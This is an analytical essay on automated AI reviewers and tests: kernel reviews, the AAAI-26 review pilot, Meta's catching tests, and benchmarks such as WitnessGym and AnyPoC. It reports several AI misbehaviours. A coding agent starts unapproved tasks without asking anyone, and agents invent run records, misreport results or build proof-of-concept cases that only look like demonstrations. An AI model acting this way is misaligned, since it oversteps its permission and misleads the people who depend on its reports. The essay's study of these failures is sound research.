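By May, kernel developers had reached different conclusions about Sashiko. Tso (2026), in *Re: Stop false review statements*, reported that the developers of the ext4 file system had first sent its reviews only to patch authors and the maintainer, then found the false-positive rate low enough to start copying the reviews to their whole mailing list. A day earlier, Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, had complained that the many false positives and misleading comments had changed his mind about the tool's usefulness. Krummrich (2026), replying in the same thread, thought the feedback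 was good for C code but not yet as good for Rust, a newer language in the kernel. None of them gave counts. Some of the disagreement may reflect differences in accuracy between types of code. If so, a single error rate for the whole kernel would not help any particular maintainer much.

Developers also disagreed about how much a false alarm matters. On the Linux news site LWN, pbonzini (2026), in *Everyone insane or what?*, pointed out that human reviewers have false positives too, but people just call them questions. pm215 replied that answering a human's mistaken question at least teaches the human something, while answering a tool's is "pure loss". A tool can learn from corrections only if somebody collects them. When a maintainer asked how to report Sashiko's mistakes, someone on the mailing list suggested filing an issue on GitHub, which is more work than most people will do for one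 wrong comment.

### False findings that add bugs

The calculations so far have counted a false block as wasted time, but it can also make the code worse. In another LWN discussion, *False positive identification rate* (Paf, 2026) cited Sashiko's results on known bugs as extensive validation. A reader called iabervon replied that these results cover only the bugs a reviewer catches. A reviewer that catches half the bugs still makes the code worse if its other comments lead developers to introduce twice as many. False findings are most dangerous when they are convincing, because developers don't reliably ignore them.

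The size of this effect depends on how often a false finding leads to a new bug. In the earlier worked example, the reviewer made 36 confirmed catches and 95 false blocks. Assuming that new bugs are as harmful as the old ones and that authors fix every caught defect, the reviewer would do more harm than good if over 38% of its false blocks led to a new bug, which seems implausibly high. With ten false blocks per catch, as in some of the repeated reviews, the threshold would be 10%, which seems more plausible in code that few people understand well.

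Nobody in the discussion had measured this share. Paf thought the worry was overblown, having never seen a bug that Sashiko firmly reported turn out to be wrong, though its more tentative comments were less good. Correct findings can also mislead. In *Neat*, calvinowens (2026) described a first review from Sashiko that correctly identified a mistake but proposed solutions that confused the author for a while.

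Blocking probably makes the problem worse. An author who doubts an advisory comment can leave the code alone, but one who faces a block has to change something or win an argument. The change may also get less scrutiny than the original patch, because everyone involved thinks of it as a fix.

### A workflow that fixes every blocking finding

In the workflow that Abdo and Brom audited, the reviewer checks each specification, plan or task list against a fixed list of defects. The coding agent that wrote the document, itself a language model, has to fix every blocking finding before showing the document to the user. The agent would therefore act on close to 100% of blocking findings, whether they were right or wrong.

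The audit covers 111 review reports on 20 documents from four projects. The reports contain 508 findings: 75 blocking, 163 serious and 270 observations. The first review raised a blocking finding for 15 of the 20 documents, including every specification and every task list. Only five of the 111 reports found no defect, although the reviewer's instructions describe that as the expected answer most of the time.

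Abdo and Brom had no independent list of real defects, so they can't say how many of the findings were correct. Poor first drafts may explain why 15 of the 20 documents were initially blocked. But if only half of the documents had a defect worth blocking, at least five of those blocks were false.

How an author could contest a blocking finding depends partly on the kind of defect. The most common reason for one was a technical claim without an entry in a required table of evidence, which the reports cited 15 times. They cited subjective acceptance criteria 11 times and verification steps that could not run as written nine times. Trying to run the step would settle a finding of the last kind. Anyone can check whether a table entry is missing, but it is harder to check whether its absence would have caused any harm. Whether a criterion is subjective is partly a matter of opinion.

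The reviewer looked at revised versions of documents 30 times after a report with no blocking findings, and it blocked the document in six of these re-reviews (one in five), the cases mentioned earlier. The 30 re-reviews used half of the reviewer's recorded tokens (the units of text that models process) in the three projects for which at least some of the main transcripts survive. Of the reviewer's 81 recorded prompts, 39 included text from the coding agent in addition to the document, such as claims that it had already fixed earlier findings, and this may have influenced the verdicts.

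One case shows how counting the findings acted on can be misleading. The coding agent misread an ambiguous reply as permission to replace some figures in a book, and added four tasks to do so. The reviewer correctly reported that nobody had approved the tasks, and rated the finding serious but not blocking. Within two minutes, the agent edited the tasks and started them without asking anyone. The authors later ordered it to undo the replacement. A simple count would probably record the finding as addressed, because the agent edited the tasks after the review.

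The audit covers one group's work. Abdo and Brom designed the workflow and are its only users. Claude Code, which carried out the workflow, also did the analysis under their direction. These problems matter more for any conclusion about whether the reviewer was useful than for the counts, which scripts produced.

### The AAAI-26 review pilot

The largest trial of automated paper review took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on a frontier model that wrote one clearly labelled review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, at under $1 per paper. OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference, donated the computing credits. The system examined each paper in five stages, in which it could use a Python interpreter to check results and mathematics, and then criticised and revised its own draft.

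The reviews were advisory. They had no scores or recommendations and didn't replace any human reviewer, but the people who decided on papers could read them. Authors whose papers reached the second phase could respond to them.

In the survey, authors and committee members answered the same questionnaire about human and AI reviews, rating their agreement with each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The organisers received 5,834 responses. On average, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors in the paper. They also agreed more strongly that AI reviews contained technical errors of their own (by 0.22 points), overemphasised minor issues (0.38) and made wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

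Biswas and colleagues conclude that participants preferred the AI reviews on technical accuracy. The responses support this conclusion for finding errors, but not for avoiding them. The responses also don't provide an error rate, because nobody checked the individual claims in the reviews. A difference of 0.22 points could come from a small increase in mistakes that many people noticed or a large increase that most people missed.

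Only 2,009 of the responses were about AI reviews, so at least 91% of the AI reviews got no response. People chose whether to respond, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to do so. Authors gave 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors rate every review more harshly than committee members do, the combined averages make human reviews look worse than they are. The preference for AI reviews was stronger among authors than among committee members.

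In 320 written comments, respondents praised the AI reviews for catching mistakes that people had overlooked, but also described factual errors and misreadings, some involving equations and tables. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. The organisers also tested the system on 783 planted errors. It caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt, but the organisers didn't report how often it raised false alarms on clean copies.

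Only 14% of committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 56% said it had not. If those answers are accurate, neither the reviews' mistakes nor the errors they correctly identified in papers affected decisions often. Both would have much more influence if a conference let the same reviews block papers, but the survey can't show which would matter more.

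## Tests written to fail on a proposed change at Meta

When Sashiko or the AAAI-26 reviewer reports a defect, the author usually gets a written argument and has to work out whether it is right. Since September 2025, Meta has run a system that writes tests intended to fail on a proposed change, so its objection is a failing test rather than a written argument. The January 2026 paper by Becker and colleagues is the fullest published account of such a system in use.

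### Weak and strong catches

Programmers mostly write tests that pass today and stay in the code to detect future mistakes. Harman and colleagues call these hardening tests. A catching test fails on the change under review. Nobody can merge it with that change, so someone has to discard the test or fix the change.

As mentioned earlier, a weak catch is any failure on the change, and a strong catch is one that reveals a real bug. Meta's system looks for regressions, so the weak catches in its results also pass on the parent. A test t is therefore a strong regression catch for a change R when:

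Passes on Parent(R) ∧ Fails on R ∧ Oracle for t on R = fail

A computer can check the first two conditions by running the test twice. The third raises the oracle problem, which is hard for Meta's system because many of the bugs it looks for don't crash the program.

Harman and colleagues set out what happens if someone acts on each possible result. For each version they ask whether the test should have passed, which amounts to asking whether the code was right on the point tested. These are the cases in which the test fails on the change and either passes on the parent or can't be built there:

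| Test on the parent | Was the parent right? | Is the change right? | Effect of blocking the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Yes | No | Stops a regression |
| Passes | No | No | Stops a faulty change to code that was already faulty |
| Passes | Yes | Yes | Wrongly stops a sound change |
| Passes | No | Yes | Wrongly stops a fix |
| Doesn't build | – | No | Stops a faulty new feature |
| Doesn't build | – | Yes | Wrongly stops a sound new feature |

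Someone who only runs the test can't tell the first four rows apart. The parent and the change can both be right if the author meant to change the behaviour, as when the shop lowered its threshold for free delivery. If a test is written from faulty code, with the fault as its expected behaviour, it blocks the fix.

### Two ways of writing the tests

Both of Meta's workflows use ideas from mutation testing, in which programmers plant small faults in working code to see whether the tests detect them. A version with a planted fault is called a mutant.

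The simpler workflow, "dodgy diff", treats the change itself as a mutant, a faulty version of the code. A language model writes tests meant to pass on the parent and fail on the change, regardless of what the change is for. Because most changes are sound, the workflow relies on later filtering to remove false alarms.

The intent-aware workflow has more steps:

1. A language model reads the code and the title and summary of the change, and infers what the author was trying to do.
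2. It lists ways in which an attempt to do that could go wrong.
3. For each of these risks, it plants a matching fault in the parent version.
4. It writes tests that pass on the parent and fail on the version with the planted fault.
5. The system runs these tests on the real change, and any that fail are weak catches.

The planted faults are guesses at the author's mistake and may not match it. Becker and colleagues rely on a long-standing finding from mutation testing that tests that detect small planted faults tend to detect real ones too.

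### An invented example

Suppose a clinic's program emails appointment reminders to patients who haven't opted out. A programmer submits a change with the title "Send reminders by text message too". The parent version is:

```python
def remind(patient):
    if patient.opted_out:
        return []
    return [Email(patient)]
```

The changed version is:

```python
def remind(patient):
    messages = []
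    if not patient.opted_out:
        messages.append(Email(patient))
    if patient.phone:
        messages.append(Text(patient))
    return messages
```

From the title, the model infers that patients with a phone number should now get a text as well as an email. One risk is that patients who opted out will start getting reminders. To plant that fault, the model deletes the opt-out check from the parent, so that the mutant emails everyone. It then writes this test:

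```python
def test_opted_out_patient_gets_nothing():
    patient = Patient(phone="555 0100", opted_out=True)
    assert remind(patient) == []
```

The test passes on the parent and fails on the mutant, which sends an unwanted email. It also fails on the real change, because the opt-out check now covers only the email and a patient who opted out still gets a text. The test is a strong catch because it detects this real fault as well as the planted one.

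Another risk is that patients will get the same reminder twice. The model plants a fault that sends every email twice, and writes a test that expects exactly one message for a patient who has a phone number and hasn't opted out. This test also passes on the parent and fails on both the mutant and the change. But its failure on the change is a false alarm, because the patient gets one email and one text, as described in the change's title. The test still passed the same checks as the strong catch. The dodgy diff workflow could easily produce the same false alarm, since the parent and the change behave differently for nearly every patient with a phone number.

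The title alone should be enough to reject the second test. Harman and colleagues make the same point with a change described in its title as adding location details to a query. A test that requires the location to stay empty will fail on this change, and a language model should be able to tell from the title that the failure is no cause for concern.

### How often the tests failed

Meta compared the two workflows with methods that write tests for the parent without knowing about the change. Three were existing hardening methods, which the team ran for ten days in November 2025 on the same changes as the two workflows. The other method, in the first row, collected tests that happened to fail on a change and pass on its parent during another tool's attempts to write hardening tests. The last column covers only changes for which the method produced at least one test.

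| Method | Tests | Weak catches | Share of tests | Share of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coincidental failures | 13,001 | 29 | 0.2% | – |
| Any passing test for the parent | 4,499 | 89 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Tests that also cover new lines of code | 1,440 | 14 | 0.9% | – |
| Tests that detect a planted fault | 754 | 6 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Dodgy diff | 1,621 | 41 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Intent-aware | 811 | 52 | 6.4% | 7.9% |

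The 22,126 tests produced 231 weak catches in total. Becker and colleagues report that their two workflows produce about four times as many weak catches as hardening methods, and 20 times as many as occur by coincidence. The fourfold figure fits a comparison with the two stricter hardening methods. Together, the new workflows had weak catches in 3.8% of their tests, less than double the 2.0% for the simplest hardening method. Per change, the dodgy diff workflow's rate was only slightly higher than the simplest method's, while the intent-aware workflow's was roughly double.

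None of these figures counts bugs. A method could quadruple its weak catches by writing more tests that fail on intended changes, so the fourfold increase that InfoQ's *Meta Reports 4x Higher Bug Detection with Just-in-Time Testing* (2026) treats as an improvement in finding bugs may not be one. If every weak catch had blocked its change, the intent-aware workflow would have stopped 49 of 617 changes, most of them probably wrongly, since Becker and colleagues say almost all weak catches are false alarms.

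### Filtering the failures

The team reviewed 600 weak catches by hand in October and November 2025 and turned the patterns they found into rules. Many of the patterns that suggest a false alarm are unrelated to whether the author intended the change. Some tests failed because the test system or a web server had broken. Others used a badly built stand-in for another part of the program, or required items to appear in a particular order when the order didn't matter.

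Other patterns suggest a real bug, such as a value that changes from true to false when nobody edited the expression that defines it, or a list that becomes empty for no visible reason. The rules also flag any change in behaviour when the author's stated purpose was to tidy the code or remove unused parts, since neither should alter what the program does.

Language models separately judge the same failures, given the test, the record of its failure, the change and the inferred intent. One score is based on how strongly Llama 3.3 70B favours "yes" or "no" when asked whether the failure is unexpected. Another is the median rating from several models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which rate the likelihood of a bug as high, medium or low.

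Discarding the failures that the language models scored lowest reduced human review by about 70%. On the 600 weak catches, more than 98% of the failures that the judges labeled false alarms were false alarms. Becker and colleagues warn against giving this figure much weight, because a judge that labeled every failure a false alarm would also score very well. They believe that the filter lost no real bugs, but it could have lost as many as eight, the number engineers confirmed in the whole trial, if it discarded 420 of the 600 and up to 2% of those were real.

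The rules and the language models agree on which failures are false alarms slightly less than chance would predict, and the two language-model scores agree only weakly with each other. Becker and colleagues take this as a sign that the assessors detect different things. To support this, they compare changes that engineers accepted with changes that engineers abandoned, reversed or sent back for more work. For dodgy diff, all three assessors were significantly more likely to report a bug in the second group. For the intent-aware workflow, which produced more of the weak catches in the comparison of methods, no assessor was significantly more likely to do so.

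Llama's score alone would be a poor basis for blocking a change. It leaned towards "bug" for 43% of the weak catches on accepted changes and 57% of those on changes that were not accepted. Neither figure is an error rate, because accepted changes can have bugs and authors abandon sound changes for many reasons. Still, 43% is hard to reconcile with the statement that almost all weak catches are false.

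### Forty-one messages

Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, the team contacted 41 engineers about the most promising failures. A short chat message described what had changed and asked whether the engineer had intended it. Eight engineers confirmed a bug, or 19.5%. Four of the eight bugs would have caused severe failures in production, according to a detailed analysis of each. Two of the others led to fixes that guard against future regressions, and the authors of the remaining two changes abandoned them. (One passage in the paper gives seven catches instead of eight and says that 43% were severe, which would be three of seven, perhaps left over from an earlier draft.)

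With only 41 cases, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 34%. The rate could be lower on ordinary changes, because the system runs only on changes that another model has flagged as high-risk, where bugs are presumably more common. Some engineers may also have missed a real problem when they said a change was intended. Becker and colleagues don't give a reason for each of the other 33 cases, but they describe the dismissals as engineers confirming that they had expected the change.

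The trial had about four false alarms for every real catch. A few months earlier, Harman and colleagues had suggested keeping precision at 80% or more and finding as many bugs as possible within that limit, arguing that engineers would tolerate one false alarm for every four real catches.

These results also show a limit of the earlier worked example, which assumed that the reviewer could build a failing case for only 5% of its false findings. That may be reasonable for a reviewer that first makes a specific claim and then tries to demonstrate it. But Meta's system starts by searching for a test that fails, so every false alarm already has a failing case, and an evidence requirement would remove none of them. Distinguishing real bugs from false alarms requires a judgement about what the author intended.

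Meta doesn't appear to have published a later confirmation rate. In a February post, Meta (2026) describes the same process without new results and says that the tests need human review only when they catch a bug. But in the trial, 33 of the 41 engineers had to consider a message that did not lead to a confirmed bug, and Meta staff had reviewed the failures before deciding whom to contact. InfoQ's April article repeats the January figures.

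### Asking and blocking

Becker and colleagues argue that a low confirmation rate is acceptable because false alarms take so little time to dismiss. Engineers told them that dismissing an intended change took a few minutes at most. At five minutes each, the 33 false alarms would have taken less than three hours, or about 20 minutes for each confirmed bug. That is very little time to spend on preventing four severe failures, but the estimate leaves out the time that Meta's staff spent reviewing hundreds of weak catches.

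False alarms took engineers little time, partly because of how the team chose and worded the messages. An engineer can quickly say whether a value was supposed to change from true to false, but takes far longer to check whether a long list was supposed to change its order, so the rules give a higher score to failures that an engineer could dismiss easily. This is consistent with the earlier threshold for blocking, which falls as false blocks become less of a burden. Engineers also only had to look at the test if the described behaviour surprised them.

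A test that blocked the merge by failing alongside the project's other tests would lose much of this advantage. The change's author would have to read a test that a machine had written overnight, work out what it checked and persuade someone to remove it. If this took an hour, the same 33 false alarms would take up about four hours of authors' time per confirmed bug. That might still be worthwhile for Meta's most sensitive code, since half the confirmed bugs were severe, but probably not for ordinary changes with fewer and milder bugs.

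Meta could keep the message and block the merge until the author answers it. Answering would still take minutes, but the author would have a reason to give the answer that allows the merge. That answer, "yes, I meant that", would be correct about four times in five, and authors who give it that often may stop checking whether it is true. The trial can't show how quickly this would happen, because it covered only 41 messages and no author had to answer one before merging.

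Meta runs the system overnight on the previous day's high-risk changes to use spare computing capacity. A version that blocked changes would have to hold each of them until the next morning or run during the day at greater expense. Harman and colleagues put the usual industry target for a first human review at about eight hours, so the wait might add little delay for many changes. It would matter more for an urgent fix that a colleague approves in ten minutes.

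### Telling intended changes from regressions

If most false alarms come from intended changes, the obvious improvement is to write down what should change before writing any tests. *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes ORION, a system developed outside Meta that does this. For each function that a pull request alters, a language model lists the behaviour that should stay the same and the behaviour that should change. ORION writes tests from both lists and runs them on the old and new versions. It then uses fixed rules and a language model to decide whether any difference is a regression. In the clinic example, "patients who opted out get no messages" would go on the first list and "patients with a phone number also get a text" on the second.

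One real case comes from the video downloader yt-dlp. A pull request was supposed to handle posts with broken video links, but it added a check that also rejected working links. ORION's list of preserved behaviour included successfully handling posts with working links. A test based on that entry passed before the change and failed after it.

On a benchmark of 154 pull requests, half of which contained a regression, ORION's best F1 score was 0.61. F1 combines precision and recall into a score between 0 and 1. An earlier tool, Testora, scored about 0.25 to 0.29 lower, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.52. These scores are hard to interpret because a useless reviewer that flagged all 154 pull requests would score 0.67. Harman and colleagues advise against F1 for such tools because it lets extra recall make up for false alarms that engineers wouldn't tolerate.

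Fu and colleagues also ran ORION on 1,459 recently merged pull requests, at about 15 minutes each. This produced nine reproducible bug candidates, and maintainers confirmed eight. That confirmation rate is far higher than Meta's, but nine candidates is very few for so many pull requests. The rate measures the accuracy of ORION's own verdicts only if it flagged nothing else. Human reviewers had already accepted these changes, so many of the easier bugs were probably gone.

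When an author has said that a change shouldn't alter any behaviour, a valid test that passes on the parent version and fails on the change is strong evidence of a mistake, either in the code or in the author's description of it. These changes would be a sensible place to try letting generated tests block a merge, provided that the team first filters out unreliable tests and those that depend on implementation details.

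## How often agents can build a failing case, and when the case misleads

Unlike Meta's system, a reviewer that works by reading makes its claim first and then has to build a failing case. If it can't build one, even a true finding is lost under an evidence requirement. The earlier worked example assumed that the reviewer succeeds 69% of the time, which matches the best average result on WitnessGym, the benchmark Qi and colleagues built to measure how well agents build failing cases.

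### Building a test for a known bug

To make each case, a coding agent planted a bug in one of six real Java projects, in code that one of the project's tests already ran. Qi and colleagues kept the case only if that test passed on the clean project and failed on the altered one. They then removed the test. The resulting 1,300 cases cost about $16,500 in total.

Each agent received the altered project and a description of the bug's type and location. It had three attempts of up to half an hour each to write a test that exposed the bug. The researchers ran each case twice, once with a list of the functions that the removed test had executed and once without. The table shows the success rates on a random sample of 900 cases.

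| Agent and model | Without the list | With the list | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 67.1% | 70.7% | 68.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.1% | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.0% | 49.8% | 47.9% |
| OpenCode, GLM-4.7 | 44.2% | 47.6% | 45.9% |
| OpenHands, Devstral 2 | 30.2% | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| OpenCode, Qwen3-Coder | 17.1% | 19.3% | 18.2% |

The best and worst averages differ by about 50 percentage points, so the effect of an evidence requirement depends heavily on which agent must meet it. At the lowest rate, the reviewer in the worked example would keep about seven of its 36 catches instead of 25. The list of functions helped surprisingly little. An agent that knows which code to run still has to choose an input, put the program into the right state and write a check that detects the wrong result.

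Current agents may well do better than these rates. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both have successors, and Qi and colleagues tested none of them as agents. They did use the newer GPT-5.6 Terra to judge how realistic the planted bugs looked, and it picked the real historical bug over the planted one 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

But the evaluation also favours the agents. Every bug has an observable effect and had already been exposed by an existing test, so the agents never faced a bug that no short test could reach. Qi and colleagues left out bugs that only slow the program down, and tests that needed a network, an outside service or particular timing. They also don't mention running the agents' tests on the clean project, which the definition of a failing case requires, so some of the successes could be tests with a wrong expected result that would fail on correct code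 too.

### Which bugs were harder to demonstrate

The ten types of planted bug fall into three groups. "API contract" bugs are mostly mistakes in how Java objects are compared or looked up. In "value flow" bugs, the code uses a missing value as if it were present. "Logic" bugs include inverted conditions, skipped counters and items stored in the wrong place.

In a separate set of 500 cases, the six agents together, when given the list of functions, succeeded on 49% of the API-contract bugs, 49% of the value-flow bugs and 48% of the logic bugs. These results hardly support Qi and colleagues' conclusion that value-flow and logic bugs are generally harder to demonstrate than API-contract bugs. Codex did best on value-flow bugs (78%, against 72% for API-contract bugs and 70% for logic bugs), while DeepSeek did worst on that type. A team can't assume from this that an evidence requirement will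 hinder the reporting of any one type most.

The length of the path through the program mattered much more. For inverted conditions, Codex succeeded 80% of the time when the original test had passed through at most 40 functions, and 52% of the time when it had passed through 121 to 150. Claude Code fell from 76% to 40%. Codex's drop was smaller across all ten types in the set of 500, from 80% to 66%. Rewriting the surrounding code also made the bug harder to demonstrate. Codex's success rate on inverted conditions fell from 80% after one round of added helper functions, extra conditions and similar changes to 59% after ten rounds.

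Requiring reproducible evidence would therefore tend to filter out bugs that appear only when many parts of a program interact. Human reviewers are also likely to miss these bugs, because the diff shows little of the execution path.

### Failing cases for bugs that don't exist

All the bugs in WitnessGym are real, so it can't show what an agent does when asked to demonstrate a bug that doesn't exist. *ANYPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 192 bug reports about seven large programs, including the Firefox and Chromium browsers and the database SQLite. Half of the reports were true and half were false. In each half, a language model had written 48 reports, and people had filed the other 48 with the projects.

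The researchers tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, first alone and then inside AnyPoC, a system that divides the work among several agents. For each report, an agent could submit a failing case or decline. The researchers checked every submitted case by hand.

| System | True reports with a valid case (of 96) | True reports with an invalid case | False reports with a case (of 96) | Share of cases that were valid |
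|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code alone | 43 | 51 | 92 | 23% |
| Codex alone | 47 | 40 | 82 | 28% |
| AnyPoC with Claude Code | 62 | 6 | 14 | 76% |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 61 | 2 | 4 | 91% |

Claude Code on its own submitted a case for 92 of the 96 false reports (96%). If a team accepted any finding that came with a purported proof of concept, its evidence requirement would remove almost none of these false reports. The rate was 85% for Codex on its own, 15% for AnyPoC with Claude Code, and 4% for AnyPoC with Codex, which is close to the 5% assumed in the worked example.

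Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards apparent success. An agent asked for a demonstration tends to produce something that looks like one. In the crudest form, the agent invents a record of a run that never happened or misreports how a run ended. Anyone can detect this by running the case.

Other cases run and print alarming output but don't demonstrate the bug. Some are separate programs that imitate the faulty code and fail without calling the real code. Others crash because of an unrelated error. Agarwal describes a subtler example from a search for flaws in the encryption library wolfSSL. A proof of concept was supposed to detect secret information leaking from the library, but it measured its own calculation instead. It would have given the same result on every run, so rerunning it would not have revealed the mistake.

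A case can also trigger real misbehaviour under conditions that never arise in practice, such as a combination of options that no user would set. Zhao and colleagues marked a case as invalid if ordinary use could trigger the bug but the case relied on internal functions, bad input data or an unrealistic set-up. Some of the 51 invalid cases that Claude Code built for true reports may have been invalid only for this reason, and a maintainer might still have found them useful.

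### A separate checker

AnyPoC handles a bug report in three stages. An analyser first reads the code and looks for factual errors in the report. If the report passes, a generator writes a case, runs it and saves the output. The generator can give up at any point, in which case AnyPoC discards the report. A checker then decides whether the case demonstrates the bug.

The checker reads the report, the case and the saved output, but can't see the generator's reasoning. It works out what a successful run should produce, such as a particular error from a memory-monitoring tool. It then copies the case into a fresh workspace, runs it and checks whether the new output contains the expected result. If its result differs from the generator's, it has to use its own. It also judges whether a real user or attacker could create the same conditions.

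In one example, a report claimed that the program was storing a 64-bit number in 32 bits, which could corrupt the number. The checker ran the case under several settings to check for a specific warning about undefined behaviour. It rejected the case because the warning never appeared.

AnyPoC built valid cases for about 64% of the true reports with either Claude Code or Codex, which is more than the agents managed alone. It cost about twice as much per report as running the agent alone, at $5.02 with Claude Code and $2.61 with Codex. For about the same money, two runs of plain Claude Code together found valid cases for 56 true reports, but someone would have had to check 366 cases to find them, compared with 82 from AnyPoC.

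The reports written by a language model make AnyPoC look better than it is. Zhao and colleagues drew the 48 false reports from ones AnyPoC had already rejected, and the 48 true ones from a bug-finding campaign that relied on AnyPoC, so it had presumably built a case for most of the true ones before. The reports filed by people are a fairer test. On those, AnyPoC with Claude Code built valid cases for 50% of the true reports and submitted cases for 17% of the false ones. With Codex, the figures were 54% and 2%.

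Half the reports in the test were true, a far higher share than in practice. By February 2026, the campaign's report-writing model had produced 1,214 reports, of which 48 were true. If AnyPoC with Codex did as well on those reports as on the whole test, it would deliver about 30 valid cases and 50 invalid ones, so about 38% of its cases would be valid. This rough estimate may be too pessimistic because some of the reports not counted as true were duplicates of real bugs.

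Even so, three of the researchers used AnyPoC in the campaign to identify 121 new bugs from about 2,700 reports on 12 programs. Developers confirmed 108 of these and had fixed 92, and they adopted 46 of the cases as permanent tests. They classified two further reports as intended behaviour but improved their documentation as a result. Rerunning the cases would not have prevented those two false alarms, because the program really did what the reports described.

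### Realistic input and wrong behaviour

A failing case can run reliably in a fresh workspace and still not show a bug. Paina and colleagues therefore gave the language models that judged findings in PROBE detailed instructions, which required them to establish two things in addition to running a proof of concept.

The input had to be realistic, meaning that the proof of concept had to enter the program as a user would, for instance through its command line or a documented function, and reach the faulty code from there. In the earlier example of a function that crashes on an empty list, a judge would search the whole repository for a caller that could pass it one. If there was none, and the documentation didn't offer the function to outside users, the judge would reject the finding as unreachable.

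The resulting behaviour also had to be wrong. A wrong answer, a crash, a hang, damaged data or a security breach counted, as long as the project claimed to support the input. A clear error message for unsupported input didn't count, even if a similar program would have accepted it. Behaviour that the project had documented as intentional didn't count either.

To confirm a finding, a judge had to describe in one sentence how the bug would arise in real use. "A user passes a malformed string" was too vague, but a user pasting in a table exported from Excel, whose line endings the program mishandles, was acceptable. Paina and colleagues also told the judges to think of the most likely reason the finding might be false, such as an earlier check that blocks the input, and to run the proof of concept through that check rather than bypass it. A reviewer could do the same before blocking a change,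 with little extra work.

Judges were instructed to interpret a failure to build a proof of concept according to its cause. If the program's own checks stopped every input before it reached the supposed bug, the failure was evidence against the finding. If the test environment was the obstacle, because the bug needed a network connection, a full disk or unusual timing, a judge could still confirm the finding by reasoning about the code, but had to record low confidence. Judges could not use this exception merely because the set-up was inconvenient, and they could not reject a finding only because they had failed to build a case.

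Agarwal's campaign is a good argument for that last restriction. Every agent that reviewed a suspected flaw in lcms2, a library that converts colours between devices, recommended dropping the finding, on the grounds that triggering the flaw would take a file of at least 174 megabytes, which an attacker could not plausibly deliver. Another agent, told to look for ways to make the attack easier, then found a 4.8-kilobyte file that triggered it. The flaw now has an entry in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities.

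Nobody has compared PROBE's judges with and without these instructions. The panel still confirmed some findings that a researcher had rejected, so the instructions didn't completely solve the problem. They are also hard to apply when someone disputes a block, because whether a scenario is realistic is a matter of judgement. But that question is narrower than whether the code has a bug, and the code's author can usually answer it.

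### Agreement among models and execution

Asking several models whether a finding is right may take less work than building a failing case, but it failed for the nonexistent OpenSSL flaw mentioned earlier. The claim was that an attacker could learn something about an encrypted message by sending altered copies and observing how the program responded. That would work only if the program responded differently to two kinds of altered copy. A test showed that the program returned identical values for both, which refuted the claim.

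Agarwal gives two counts of the agents that endorsed this claim. In the account of the case, Agarwal mentions ten agents assigned to check the claim, including one acting as senior arbiter. Elsewhere the count is more than 80, the number deployed in the whole OpenSSL campaign at that point.

Agarwal responded by making a test compulsory and assigning agents to attack each claim. In the final version, one agent first argues that the flaw is real, while two others, who see the claim but not the argument for it, try to refute it. Claims that survive go through a larger round of the same kind. Each remaining claim then needs a test that demonstrates the flaw when run, and a model from a different company makes a last attempt to refute it.

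Over 31 days and seven targets, about 21% of roughly 171 candidates survived, or about 36. The first round of argument removed about 63% of the candidates and the second removed about 42% of the rest. That would leave about 37, so execution apparently removed very few. The figures are approximate because Agarwal assigned the rejections to stages afterwards and the procedure changed during the campaign. On two later targets, when the procedure was more settled, 5 of 30 candidates survived.

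A survival rate doesn't measure how many of the decisions were right. Outside parties accepted several of the surviving flaws as real, for example by cataloguing them or merging a fix. But nobody systematically checked the rejected candidates, which included the lcms2 flaw until a person intervened.

The campaign also had no controlled comparison. One experienced person ran it, chose the targets and kept revising the procedure. The first attempt on OpenSSL used more than 80 agents and found no flaw that received a catalogue entry, while about 15 agents found two in libfuse, a library for building file systems. Agarwal acknowledges that libfuse may have been an easier target. To measure what the compulsory test adds, someone would have to run the same candidates through the method with and without the test.

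AnyPoC rejected false reports at similar stages. On average, its analyser made 72% of these rejections, before the system had built any case. The generator made 21%, by giving up, and the checker made 7.5%. The checker only saw reports that had got past the other two stages, so its small share doesn't show that it is unimportant. Zhao and colleagues didn't run the system without the checker.

Reading works well when the answer is written down somewhere. According to one report about Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly programs, a certain call broke the rules of the Rust language. The analyser compared two versions of Rust's documentation, found that the rule had changed and rejected the report. HalluJudge, a filter for automated review comments, also relies on reading. A language model judges whether the code change supports each comment, without running any code. A filter like this can remove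 a comment about a variable that doesn't exist with little computation. It would probably have let the OpenSSL claim through, because that claim described the code accurately and was wrong only about what the code would do.

It therefore makes sense to filter findings by reading first and then test those that remain, but the reading stage can discard true reports. AnyPoC declined to build a case for 28 of the 96 true reports with Claude Code and 33 with Codex. Zhao and colleagues attribute the higher number to Codex rejecting reports more readily at the analysis stage. A team could lose fewer true reports by letting the reading stage discard only findings that contradict something specific in the code or documentation.

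### Defects that resist a failing case

Some real defects are hard to demonstrate however capable the agent is. A race condition appears only when two operations happen in an unlucky order, and a test for one can pass a thousand times before it fails. A programmer can often force the bad order by adding a pause between two steps. That makes the failure repeatable, but whoever wrote the change can object that the pause is artificial. Unless the reviewer can show how the same delay would arise in use, they still have to argue about the code.

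Other bugs need a particular operating system, device or configuration. Paina and colleagues excluded projects that depended on special hardware, but 10.8% of the bugs that maintainers fixed still appeared only in a specific environment, compared with 4.7% of the bugs that agents reported. Another 3.8% of the maintainers' bugs and 0.7% of the agents' needed someone to look at the output, for example to spot a badly drawn page. A specific input alone triggered 74% of the maintainers' bugs and 84% of the agents'.

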